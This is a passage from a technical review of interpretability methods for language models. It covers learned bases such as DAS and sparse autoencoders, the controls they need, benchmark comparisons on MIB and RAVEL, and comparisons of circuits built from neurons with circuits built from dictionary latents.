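This is a good reason to use a rotation by default, at least on this task, because the rotation's score reflected whether the model had learned anything. It isn't evidence that networks encode every feature linearly. Sutter and colleagues describe the choice as a dilemma, since a linear map may miss some features, while an unrestricted one can find features that the network doesn't use. But a curved representation doesn't always require a nonlinear map. Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations of character counts lie on a curve, yet swapping values in a six-dimensional linear subspace was enough to change the model's line-breaking.

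The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that building such a map would require perfect information about the network and its inputs, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. A good score on new inputs should therefore be some evidence that the model uses the learned basis. But their own maps passed a held-out test on untrained models, so testing on new examples of the same kind isn't enough. New templates and new answer words would make the test harder.

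Another response is to limit how complex the map can be, but then researchers have to choose the limit. Sutter and colleagues compare this with an older debate about probes, in which researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity. They never agreed on a rule. Geiger and colleagues had already noted that DAS could in principle use nonlinear maps, but expected them to be hard to find. Such maps no longer seem hard to find. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that nonlinear maps brought substantial gains in locating causal variables in a competition built on the *MIB* benchmark. These gains are hard to interpret without the same map's score on an untrained model.

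### Activations outside the normal range

The mixed direction in the toy network works only because it moves h₂ to a value that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) investigates how often interventions push a network's activations outside their normal range, and when this matters.

Swapping coordinates between two normal activations can easily produce one outside the normal range. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, with the base at (0, r) and the source at (r, 0). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough swaps of this kind, some will produce activations outside the normal range unless that range is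 a box with its sides parallel to the axes. With a learned rotation, the same condition applies to the rotated axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in three common methods: patching along a difference of means, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. For each method, they compared the distribution of altered activations with that of normal activations, using the distance between normal activations as a baseline. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

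An intervention can move activations away from normal values without doing harm, as the toy network shows. Swapping along the correct direction, (0, 0, 1), gives the state (1, 0, 5), which no input produces because h₁ and h₃ are always equal on normal inputs. This mismatch is harmless because h₁ has no effect on the output. The state is 2.83 from the nearest normal one, farther than (3, 2, 1), the result of the misleading swap, which is 2.45 away. A large distance from normal activations is therefore poor evidence by itself that an intervention is misleading.

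Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later computations give the same result with or without it. If a later layer multiplies the activation vector by a matrix W, this holds for any added vector v with Wv = 0. It can also hold when later layers use only part of the information. For example, if they use only a number's sign, doubling the number makes no difference.

Whether a departure is harmless also depends on what the researcher claims. If an intermediate layer responds to the departure but a later layer cancels the response, the departure doesn't affect the output. The researcher could then safely make claims about the output, but not necessarily about the intermediate layer.

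An unnatural activation can be harmful in two ways. It can produce the expected output through a normally inactive pathway, as (3, 2, 1) does, or it can change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Researchers can look for these changes in behaviour by comparing the model's whole output distribution, not just the expected answer, and by applying the same intervention in other contexts.

Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss that keeps the altered activations closer to normal ones. In the Alpaca setting, this reduced the departures without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. On synthetic tasks, a second version that applies only to the directions with a causal role made the interventions work better on inputs unlike those used in training. The second version seems preferable in principle because it doesn't penalise harmless departures like the one in (1, 0, 5).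 Grant and colleagues present both versions as a first step.

### Controls for sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder doesn't learn its directions from the effects of interventions, so it needs some different controls. One is to train it again with a different random seed and see whether the result holds for the new latents.

Li trained eight pairs of TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Six pairs differed in their initial weights, and the other two shared initial weights but received the data in different orders. All eight reconstructed the activations almost equally well, leaving 10.9% of the variance unexplained in layer 3 and about 15.5% in layer 4. But when Li transferred an attribution graph from one run to another and kept only the latents that the second run had selected, the graph lost much of its content.

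The lost part belonged to latents that scored just below the TopK cutoff. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from which latents TopK selects rather than which directions the SAEs have learned. The selection is easy to disturb, since in Li's experiments with public SAEs, reducing a single latent's activation by 10% changed the next layer's selection in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. Researchers comparing two seeds should look at the scores before selection as well as the active latents.

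Two dictionaries can also have different latents but give the same result when a group of latents is ablated. Many different pairs of latents can rebuild the activation vector (1, 0). Ablating one latent leaves a different vector for each pair, so the effects may differ, but ablating both always leaves (0, 0). If ablating a group has the same effect in dictionaries trained with different seeds, but ablating its individual latents doesn't, the researcher can make claims only about the group.

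A second control is to train the SAE on an untrained transformer. Even with random weights, a transformer's activations depend on the input tokens, so a latent might respond reliably to commas or to the word "dog" even though the model has learned nothing. If people find these latents as easy to label as the trained model's, the trained model's labels may describe patterns in the text more than anything the model has learned. This control is most useful for claims based on when latents are active, and less useful for claims about ablation effects, because an untrained model has no behaviour worth explaining.

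The third control replaces the learned dictionary with random directions and repeats the rest of the experiment, including the selection of latents. Selection alone can recover much of a feature's direction if the dictionary is large. Fifty random directions in 512 dimensions together capture on average about 10% of the squared length of any given feature's direction. The best 50 out of 32,768, the size of the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained, capture most of it. A trained mask over random directions might therefore perform well, so we can attribute the result to the SAE only if a mask over its latents performs better.

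Marks and colleagues ablated random latents from the same dictionary as a control, which shows that the chosen latents matter more than others. A comparison with a random dictionary instead tests whether learning the directions was worthwhile.

### The minimum to report

Every result from a learned basis should come with two comparisons. The first is with an intervention that does nothing, with both scored on newly worded inputs that were not used in training or selection. The second is with the score of the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the developers have released a checkpoint from before the model learned the task, it is a good additional control because its activations already reflect some of the statistics of real text.

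The remaining controls depend on the basis:

| Basis | Control to report | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direction among MLP neurons | The swap without the direction's disconnected part, and a swap of the whole MLP | Both effects are small |
| Any learned subspace | Distance from normal activations along directions that affect the output | The effect depends on values that no input produces |
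| Nonlinear map | The score of a rotation, and of the same nonlinear map on an untrained model | Only the nonlinear map succeeds, and it also succeeds on the untrained model |
| Latents of a sparse dictionary | The same intervention with another training seed | The effect disappears or changes direction |
| Latents chosen by a trained mask | The same selection from a random dictionary | The random directions do about as well |

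## Comparing the bases when the variable is known

A learned basis can pass every control and still be no better than coordinates that don't have to be learned. Testing this requires a variable that the researcher can name in advance, several bases for the same activation vectors, and the same method of choosing coordinates in each basis. *MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, sets up this comparison for variables in four language models.

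### One mask for every basis

Mueller and colleagues train the same kind of mask over standard coordinates, principal components and the latents of publicly available sparse autoencoders. They use the same input pairs and labels for all three, so only the basis differs.

The comparison also includes two methods that need no mask. One swaps the whole vector. The other, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns its directions from the labels, so it also differs from a masked basis in how much the labels can shape the result.

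In most tasks, every method works on the residual stream at the same few token positions. At each layer, the researchers keep the position with the best score. They also drop inputs that the model answers incorrectly.

The input pairs have to be chosen so that swapping the variable and swapping the finished answer lead to different outputs. In one multiple-choice example, the base question states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, and "brown" is option D. The causal model first finds the position of the correct option (fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the source question labels its options Q, R, S and T, and the second is correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the letter of the base question's second option. Swapping in the source's finished answer should give R, and an intervention that has no effect leaves the answer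 as D.

### What the scores show

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in percent at each method's best layer, for three of the benchmark's variables.

| Variable and model | DAS | Standard coordinates | Principal components | Latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position in multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 91 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 85 | 71 | 70 | 72 | 62 |
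| Carry digit in addition, Llama-3.1 | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |

DAS scores highest in every row, but even an intervention that does nothing scores above zero. For the continent, half of the base prompts ask about another attribute, such as the country, and their answers should stay the same, so doing nothing scores at least 50. For the answer position, some pairs change only the option letters, and doing nothing is correct for those too. If the benchmark's three kinds of pairs count equally, doing nothing scores about 33.

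Small differences in the top row mean very little, because the multiple-choice task has only 50 public test questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect that its roughly 100 training questions are too few to compute good principal components. When scores are averaged over all layers instead of taken at the best one, principal components score 53 for the answer position in Llama, compared with 66 for standard coordinates and 58 for latents.

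Mueller and colleagues conclude that the latents are "not better than neurons", and their full results support this wording. They compare latents with standard coordinates 16 times, counting each variable in each model separately. At the best layer, latents score one point higher in three comparisons and 1 to 19 points lower in the other 13. Averaged over layers, they score lower in all 16, though sometimes by only one point. Principal components come closer to standard coordinates at the best layer, where they score one point higher in five of 18 comparisons and tie in one.

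"Neurons" here are standard coordinates, nearly all of them entries of the residual stream, so the results say little about MLP neurons.

Standard coordinates perform surprisingly well in the residual stream, where nothing in the architecture favours them. But a mask can select any number of coordinates, so a high score doesn't mean that the variable occupies only a few of them.

The choice of basis also matters more for some variables than for others. For the finished answer to a multiple-choice question, swapping the whole vector scores 99 or 100 at its best layer in every model, so a better basis could hardly improve the result. DAS does slightly worse than the coordinate mask on some of these tests. For the country of a city in Gemma-2, DAS leads the coordinates by only two points at the best layer, 67 to 65.

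The gap almost disappears for the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 small's two-name task, indirect object identification. The researchers intervened on the outputs of four attention heads and measured the squared error in predicting how strongly the model would prefer one name to the other. The error was 2.20 with DAS, 2.22 with coordinates and 2.24 with principal components. Swapping whole heads gave 2.45, so most of the accuracy came from choosing the right heads.

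### A variable that may not exist

The carry digit is the hardest of the variables. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so a person adding on paper carries a 1 into the tens column, while 30 + 47 has no carry. If a model stores the carry separately, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the first answer from 42 to 32.

No basis achieved this reliably. In Gemma-2, all scores were between 35 and 44, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance, and DAS was at the bottom of that range. They see faint signs of success in Llama-3.1 and suggest that tokenization may explain the difference, since Llama's tokenizer encodes a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma's splits it into digits.

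They offer two explanations for the failure. The models may store the carry in a form that no linear subspace captures, or they may not use a carry at all. The second explanation seems at least as likely for Llama. Feucht and colleagues swapped the sum itself in the same model with an IIA of 96.6%, so linear subspaces can capture some of its arithmetic. A model that can read 17 and 25 as whole numbers also has no obvious need to add them column by column.

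When all the bases fail like this, their ranking is not informative. DAS's seven-point lead over coordinates in Llama shows only that DAS found something that affects the tens digit somewhat more often.

### Separating facts about one city

The continent scores come from prompts that Mueller and colleagues adapted from *RAVEL*, whose experiments used Llama2-7B. *RAVEL* covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A researcher swaps part of the residual stream at the entity's last token, then measures how often the target attribute changes to the source's value and how often the other attributes stay the same. The score is the average of these two percentages.

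The table gives this score at the best layer, for entities and for prompt templates that were absent from training.

| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask over coordinates | 53.7 | 53.9 |
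| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

(The adversarial probe looks for the subspace whose removal makes an attribute hardest for a linear classifier to predict. The multi-task versions also train on the attributes that should stay the same.)

Doing nothing scores about 50 by this formula, since it preserves every other attribute and almost never changes the target. Principal components and latents both score below that level, and the ordinary coordinate mask scores close to it. These bases may still change the target, but their damage to other attributes offsets any gain in the score. The two percentages are therefore more useful separately than as an average.

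The comparison is also less fair to latents than the one in *MIB*. *RAVEL* used a linear classifier to choose principal components and latents, but trained the coordinate mask on the effects of swaps, so the gap between 48.6 and 52.2 could come from the selection method rather than the basis. The latents had a second disadvantage because the model continued from the autoencoder's reconstruction without the error term.

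Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. All five methods that trained on labels struggled to change a city's country without its language, or its latitude without its longitude, though they could separate language from continent. If the same pairs are hard to separate across several bases and training objectives, the model itself most likely encodes them together.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the selection problem by training a mask over each basis. They used only two attributes of cities, country and continent, and only the 40 single-token cities for which GPT-2 small gets both right. They tested four public autoencoders: a TopK one from OpenAI, a standard one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo that were also trained to preserve the model's output.

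The table shows scores for swapping the country while preserving the continent. The last two columns show how often the model still got the country right when it continued from an unedited reconstruction.

| Basis | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Country still known, layer 1 | Country still known, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coordinates | 71 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
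| OpenAI latents | 73 | 70 | 95 | 88 |
| Bloom latents | 43 | 64 | 56 | 77 |
| Apollo latents (two autoencoders) | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 | 67 and 1 | 84 and 83 |

Only the OpenAI autoencoder matched the coordinates. Part of the trouble with the others is reconstruction. If the model no longer knows which country a city is in, no choice of latents will make a swap look good. (The layer 1 figures for one Apollo autoencoder are hard to reconcile, since country swaps succeeded 86% of the time although the reconstruction left only 1% of the knowledge intact.)

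The coordinates themselves were a weak baseline. To transfer the country at layer 1, the mask swapped nearly all of the vector's entries (89%), which transferred the country 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time. To transfer the continent, the mask swapped few of the entries (12%), which preserved the country 97% of the time but transferred the continent only 48% of the time.

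Either extreme gets some continents right simply because two cities are often on the same continent. A score of 71 or 72 may therefore be barely better than no separation.

DAS trained its rotation and mask together. It swapped 76% of the rotated vector for the country and 21% for the continent, shares similar to those for the other bases, but it got both attributes right at least 93% of the time. The difference must therefore come from the rotation, not from the number of coordinates swapped. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that the two facts must then lie in separate linear subspaces, and that an autoencoder whose latents spanned those subspaces could do as well as DAS.

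The researchers built 1,600 pairs from the 40 cities and split the pairs at random. Cities in the test pairs therefore also appeared in training, which made the test easier. The 94% result doesn't show that the learned subspaces would work for a new city.

### Newer ways to map the activations

The *MIB* leaderboard stayed open after publication, and a shared task in 2025 invited new entries. In the part on variables, a single team submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the learned features through a tanh function, which maps each number into the range −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network before the tanh.

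Arad and colleagues, who organised the task, report large gains for attributes of cities in Llama-3.1. At the best layer, the tanh version raised the score for the country from 64 to 79, for the language from 70 to 79 and for the continent from 83 to 89. The version with the extra network was no better on these variables (78, 79 and 89), but it raised the score for the answer position in multiple choice from 91 with DAS to 94. On the carry digit, the tanh version scored 65, the same as DAS.

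The organisers warn that such a map might compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for further controls. Sutter and colleagues had shown how serious this risk is for flexible nonlinear maps. How far it applies here depends on whether the final test uses the extra network, which Arad and colleagues describe as active only during training. If the final test then swaps an ordinary linear subspace, the gain would mean that DAS had been finding a poor subspace and that the extra network helped training find a better one.

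Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, obtained gains without using labels to learn the basis. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, divides activation space into regions. Each region has a centre and ten directions of its own, along which the activations in that region vary most. The method approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ Σ Rₖ(x)(μₖ + Wₖzₖ)

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are its directions, and zₖ says how far x lies from the centre along each of them. The weight Rₖ(x) is the probability that x belongs to the region. One region in Llama-3.1 covers films, and its directions separate genres. Another covers the word "National", and its directions separate the contexts in which the word appears.

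The researchers fitted up to 32,000 regions to 100 million activation vectors from general text. In localisation tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the resulting coordinates did better than large sparse autoencoders. They also beat the trained mask over standard coordinates on five of eight tasks and were often competitive with DAS.

Five out of eight is a modest lead, but it suggests that the poor results for latents in *MIB* come from how sparse autoencoders divide the space, and that a basis learned without labels can improve on the standard coordinates. An autoencoder has to describe a curved or many-sided concept with separate directions that apply everywhere, while a mixture can use different directions in different parts of the space.

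### Does DAS win because it trains for the test?

DAS adjusts its directions until swaps produce the labels, and the benchmarks measure how often they do, so we would expect it to score highest. Mueller and colleagues make the same point and treat its score as a "skyline" for judging bases learned without labels.

This objection doesn't apply to the comparison of latents with standard coordinates, since both masks are trained for the test in the same way. It also can't explain all of DAS's lead over those masks. In the *RAVEL* experiments, the multi-task versions of DAS and of the coordinate mask had the same training goals, but DAS still scored 6.4 points higher on new entities and 11.7 points higher on new templates.

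DAS has more freedom than a mask. A mask over Llama2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 adjustable numbers, one per coordinate. Multi-task DAS achieved its high scores with roughly 160 directions, about 4% of the number of coordinates. Each direction has 4,096 entries, for a total of more than 600,000 numbers.

DAS appears to have used some of this freedom to learn about particular entities. Its multi-task version dropped from 65.6 on familiar entities in new templates to 60.1 on new entities, while the multi-task mask scored almost the same on both (53.9 and 53.7). DAS's lead on new entities is therefore the better estimate of the benefit of learned directions, and it is about half the lead on new templates.

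Testing on new entities rules out memorisation but not accidental structure. A search on an untrained model would test for accidental structure, but the *MIB* baselines don't include one.

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe that IIA uses only the causal model's predicted answer, not the rest of the algorithm. Their newer method therefore gets its labels from the researcher, who supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them.

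Suppose the base input is a multiple-choice question with options labelled X, C, P and A, and the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.05 each. Rescaled to sum to one over the four options, the second option's probability is 82%. If the model favours the fourth option on the source input, then under the rule its answer on the base should move to the base's own fourth option, A. Training looks for a linear subspace that has this effect when swapped. The inputs are paired at random, and no correct answers are needed because the training targets come from the model's own probabilities.

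On *MIB*, the method did about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training. When the researchers withheld the correct answers to science questions, the method tracked the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers. This weakens the suspicion that DAS depends on carefully chosen pairs. But the training still rewards swaps for producing the predicted effect, so the objection about the test still applies.

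### A supervised basis that never sees the test

A stronger answer would be a basis that uses labels but doesn't train on the effects of interventions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name that the model should give, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of each attribute, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. The vector for "the answer is John", for example, is

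u(John) = mean over prompts whose answer is John − mean over all prompts

The difference of class means can be extended to attributes with many values by giving each value a vector u, which is the mean activation for that value minus the overall mean. The overall mean plus one such vector for each attribute approximates the activation. To change the answer from John to Mary, the researcher adds u(Mary) − u(John) to the activation. If the overall mean is (1, 1), the John mean is (3, 1) and the Mary mean is (1, 4), then u(John) is (2, 0) and u(Mary) is (0, 3). The edit then turns an activation of (4, 2) into (2, 5).

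The researchers tested these dictionaries on groups of attention heads that earlier work had found to matter for the task:

- To see whether the reconstructions were sufficient, they put them in place of the real activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name survived.
- To see whether they were necessary, they kept only the average activation and the reconstruction error, and checked that the preference fell about as far as under mean ablation.
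- To test control, they edited one attribute and counted how often the model's next token matched the one it gives with the real activation from a prompt changed in the same way.

The supervised dictionaries did well on all of these tests. Because they were built without using interventions, their success is independent evidence that the heads' outputs contain separate directions for the three attributes. It also supports the broader claim that directions other than single coordinates can be good units, at least in this task.

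Makelov and colleagues then used the dictionaries as a standard for evaluating sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder may divide the information differently, so they didn't require its latents to match the supervised vectors. For each edit, they chose one latent to remove and one to add, to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. They also measured how much of the reconstruction the edit replaced, because an autoencoder with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by replacing everything at once.

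The results depended on both the type of autoencoder and its training data. Standard autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts gave good reconstructions but were much worse for editing than the supervised dictionaries. TopK autoencoders trained on the same prompts were competitive with the supervised dictionaries, and so, to a lesser extent, were gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. This was clearest when the researchers could choose any latents, not just those with a suitable interpretation. Autoencoders with random directions that stayed fixed during training did much worse, so learning the directions had helped.

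Standard autoencoders trained on general web text were worse at both reconstruction and edits than those trained on the task. The latents in *MIB* also came from general-purpose autoencoders, so their low scores may partly reflect the training text. A researcher who already has a few thousand prompts for a task could train an autoencoder on them before giving up on latents.

That advice comes from a task in which every prompt follows a template, each attribute takes discrete values, and earlier research had already identified the relevant attributes. Makelov and colleagues tried other sets of attributes and found none that worked better, but they acknowledge that finding good ones takes considerable effort for each new task. A supervised dictionary with the wrong attributes would set the standard too low, and an autoencoder could then match it without capturing what the model uses.

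## Comparing neurons and dictionary latents in circuits and steering

A basis that isolates one named variable well may still work poorly for other tasks, such as finding the smallest set of units that accounts for a whole behaviour, or changing a unit's activation to steer what the model writes. Researchers have compared neurons with SAE latents on both tasks, and which did better has varied with the details of the test.

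### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a small set of a model's units (nodes) and the causal connections between them (edges) that a researcher proposes as the explanation of one behaviour. One neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes.

To test a circuit C, the researcher mean-ablates every node outside it and checks how much of the behaviour survives. If m(C) is the average output measure in that run, m(M) the measure for the intact model M, and m(∅) the measure after ablating every node, then

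faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula, but the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

Suppose the intact model gives the right verb a logit 4 higher than the wrong verb, and ablating every node reduces this difference to 0.5. If the difference is 3.3 when only the circuit is kept, faithfulness is 0.8. If it is 0.85 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 0.1.

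Measuring completeness can reveal a mistake that measuring faithfulness doesn't. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right verb, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron still produces the right verb when the researcher ablates the circuit.

### Subject-verb agreement, first result

Marks and colleagues used both scores to compare latents with neurons on four types of sentence:

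| Sentence type | Beginning | Right verb | Verb after changing the subject's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each type has 300 training pairs, in which the two inputs differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and 40 held-out pairs. The researchers used their gradient estimates on the training pairs to choose each circuit's nodes, then measured the circuit on the held-out pairs. Lowering the threshold for including a node gives a larger circuit, so each basis produces a curve of faithfulness against size.

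Latent circuits needed far fewer nodes than neuron circuits. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes in a latent circuit explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few nodes of a latent circuit also removed the model's ability to choose the verb. Doing the same with neurons meant ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

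Crowdworkers also rated Pythia's latents as significantly more interpretable than its neurons. The circuits inspected for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some latents detected the number of the subject, some detected where the clause began or ended, and others promoted singular or plural verbs. Gemma also had latents that stayed active through a whole noun phrase and tracked its number. These circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

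The size comparison favours latents in one respect, because Marks and colleagues let the SAE's reconstruction errors serve as nodes, and each error is a whole vector, whereas a neuron is one number. They acknowledge that this is unfair and also tested circuits without the errors. Leaving out the residual-stream SAEs' errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the circuits' maximum faithfulness. Leaving out the attention and MLP SAEs' errors did less damage.

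The "neurons" were also a weak baseline, because Marks and colleagues used the word for any standard coordinate.

### Measuring before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues repeated this agreement test in Llama-3.1-8B, where they achieved the hundredfold reduction in circuit size with MLP neurons. They compared the neurons, measured before the down-projection, with the entries of the MLP's output after it.

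The down-projection can make this much difference because each neuron writes a fixed vector into the output, and that vector generally has thousands of nonzero entries. If one neuron distinguishes singular from plural subjects, a circuit can keep this information with a single node before the projection, but the projection spreads it across thousands of entries, and a circuit that keeps ten of them loses nearly all of it.

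The estimated effects fit this explanation. MLP neurons had more extreme scores than the other coordinates, so the top few accounted for more of the total. Important neurons were also spread across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring entries of MLP outputs were mostly in the last two.

### RelP and the remaining gap

Circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of latents when nodes were scored with integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues had used. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to RelP (relevance patching), which they developed at the same time as another group.

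Integrated gradients took ten backward passes in this experiment, and its estimates can be noisy in deep models. RelP takes a single backward pass through a simplified version of the model, in which three operations become linear for the input at hand:

- Normalisation divides by the number it computed on this input, which RelP treats as a constant.
- Each attention head keeps the attention weights it had on this input.
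- The MLP's nonlinearity, x·σ(x), multiplies x by a constant, the value of σ(x) on this input.

A node's score is then the difference in its value between the two inputs, multiplied by the gradient in the simplified model.

Llama's MLPs need one more correction, because each neuron's value is the product of two functions of the incoming vector. Suppose these factors are 2 and 3, so the product is 6. The gradient with respect to the first factor is 3, so multiplying the factor by its gradient gives it a score of 6. The second factor also scores 6, and the total of 12 is twice the product. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication so that the scores in one layer add up to the same total as in the next.

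With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped MLP-output SAE latents only slightly and residual-stream SAE latents not at all, so neuron circuits ended up about as sparse as circuits of MLP latents. The researchers used the simplified model only to choose nodes and ran the final tests on the original model, so a bad simplification would have made the neuron circuits look worse than they are.

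The pattern was much the same in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and in Llama when circuits were traced without matched pairs. In Gemma-2-2B, neurons stayed competitive even with SAEs of about 65,000 latents.

RelP may not have the same advantage for larger units. On *MIB*'s separate test of finding the attention heads and MLP blocks behind a behaviour, its average error in Llama was 0.08, the same as a simpler gradient method's. RelP also holds the attention weights constant, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on where later heads attend.

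The count of 200 neurons excludes attention heads. All nodes in this test come from one kind of vector, so the heads keep running when a researcher ablates the other MLP neurons. In "The secretaries near the cars", some head has to carry the information that "secretaries" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb, but the circuit doesn't include that head.

### From Dallas to Austin

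Arora and colleagues also traced circuits for two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An earlier study of another model had used transcoders to find separate units for the state and the capital. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether plain neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B showed the same steps.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's most likely next token.

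Steering five of the six groups changed the answer in a way that fitted their supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. Multiplying its activation by a factor between 0 and 2 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

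This is good evidence that a few neurons can have large and specific effects. It is weaker evidence that the whole neuron circuit is readable, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and knew from the earlier study which groups to expect. The other 234 neurons also had high scores, but the steering tests can succeed without anyone finding their roles.

### A small circuit can still be hard to read

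A count of nodes doesn't show whether each node has one meaning. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase and found many neurons with sensible roles, such as one in layer 17 that was active on plural nouns in several languages. But MLP neurons in Llama can take large negative or positive values, and the two signs often correspond to different things. A neuron in layer 19 was negative on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Its automatic descriptions didn't mention English plurals, so a researcher who relied on them would have missed why the neuron was in the circuit.

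Starting from the 1,000 top-scoring neurons, RelP needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

The tasks are also narrow. The agreement test uses short sentences built from templates and compares only two verb forms. Two hundred neurons may be enough to choose between those forms but far too few for a behaviour such as summarising a document.

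Even so, the result means that SAE experiments should include a comparison with MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues recommend one for every new dictionary method, with the neurons selected in the same way as the latents. The transcoder work they followed up had compared its units only with neurons selected by how active they were, so it gives little evidence of how well neurons selected by their effects would have done.

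### Factual knowledge

Latents did much better than MLP neurons in a comparison by Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*. The researchers asked Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to complete simple facts, such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is", and used two measures:

- The probability drop is the fraction of the right answer's probability that disappears after ablation of the selected units.
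- The interpretability score is a correlation. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, sees three facts on which a unit is highly active and predicts its activation on six others. The researchers then correlate these predictions with the true activations.

| Units | Probability drop, 2B | Probability drop, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, residual stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
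| Latents, residual stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Latents, MLP activations | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| MLP neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The first row has an advantage over the last because the residual stream includes the output of all earlier layers rather than one MLP. The third row is a fairer comparison with the last because its latents reconstruct the activations of the same neurons. Its lead over the last row in probability drop is smaller than the first row's but still large (0.73 to 0.45 in the 2B model).

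Other ways of decomposing the MLP activations did worse than the SAE. In the 2B model, principal components gave a probability drop of 0.45, the same as neurons, and independent components (directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible) gave 0.58. Random directions gave 0.05.

The probability drops are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues ablated latents by replacing the activation vector with a reconstruction from the remaining latents. They didn't add back the reconstruction error, so some of the drop may come from the missing error.

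Chen and colleagues also selected latents and neurons differently. They took the latents whose activation on a fact was at least 30% of the highest, but chose neurons by integrated gradients. On the agreement task, choosing neurons by integrated gradients gave worse neurons than choosing them with RelP, so RelP might give neurons with a larger effect here too.

These problems don't affect the interpretability scores in the same way, and on those scores latents do much better than neurons. The gap remained when the researchers scored highly active units one at a time, with latents at about 0.7 and neurons below 0.4. They also varied the share of facts from five chosen relations in a set of 2,591 facts. The latents associated with those relations became steadily more active as the share rose. The neurons were active even when the share was zero, and their activity changed little between 60%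 and 100%.

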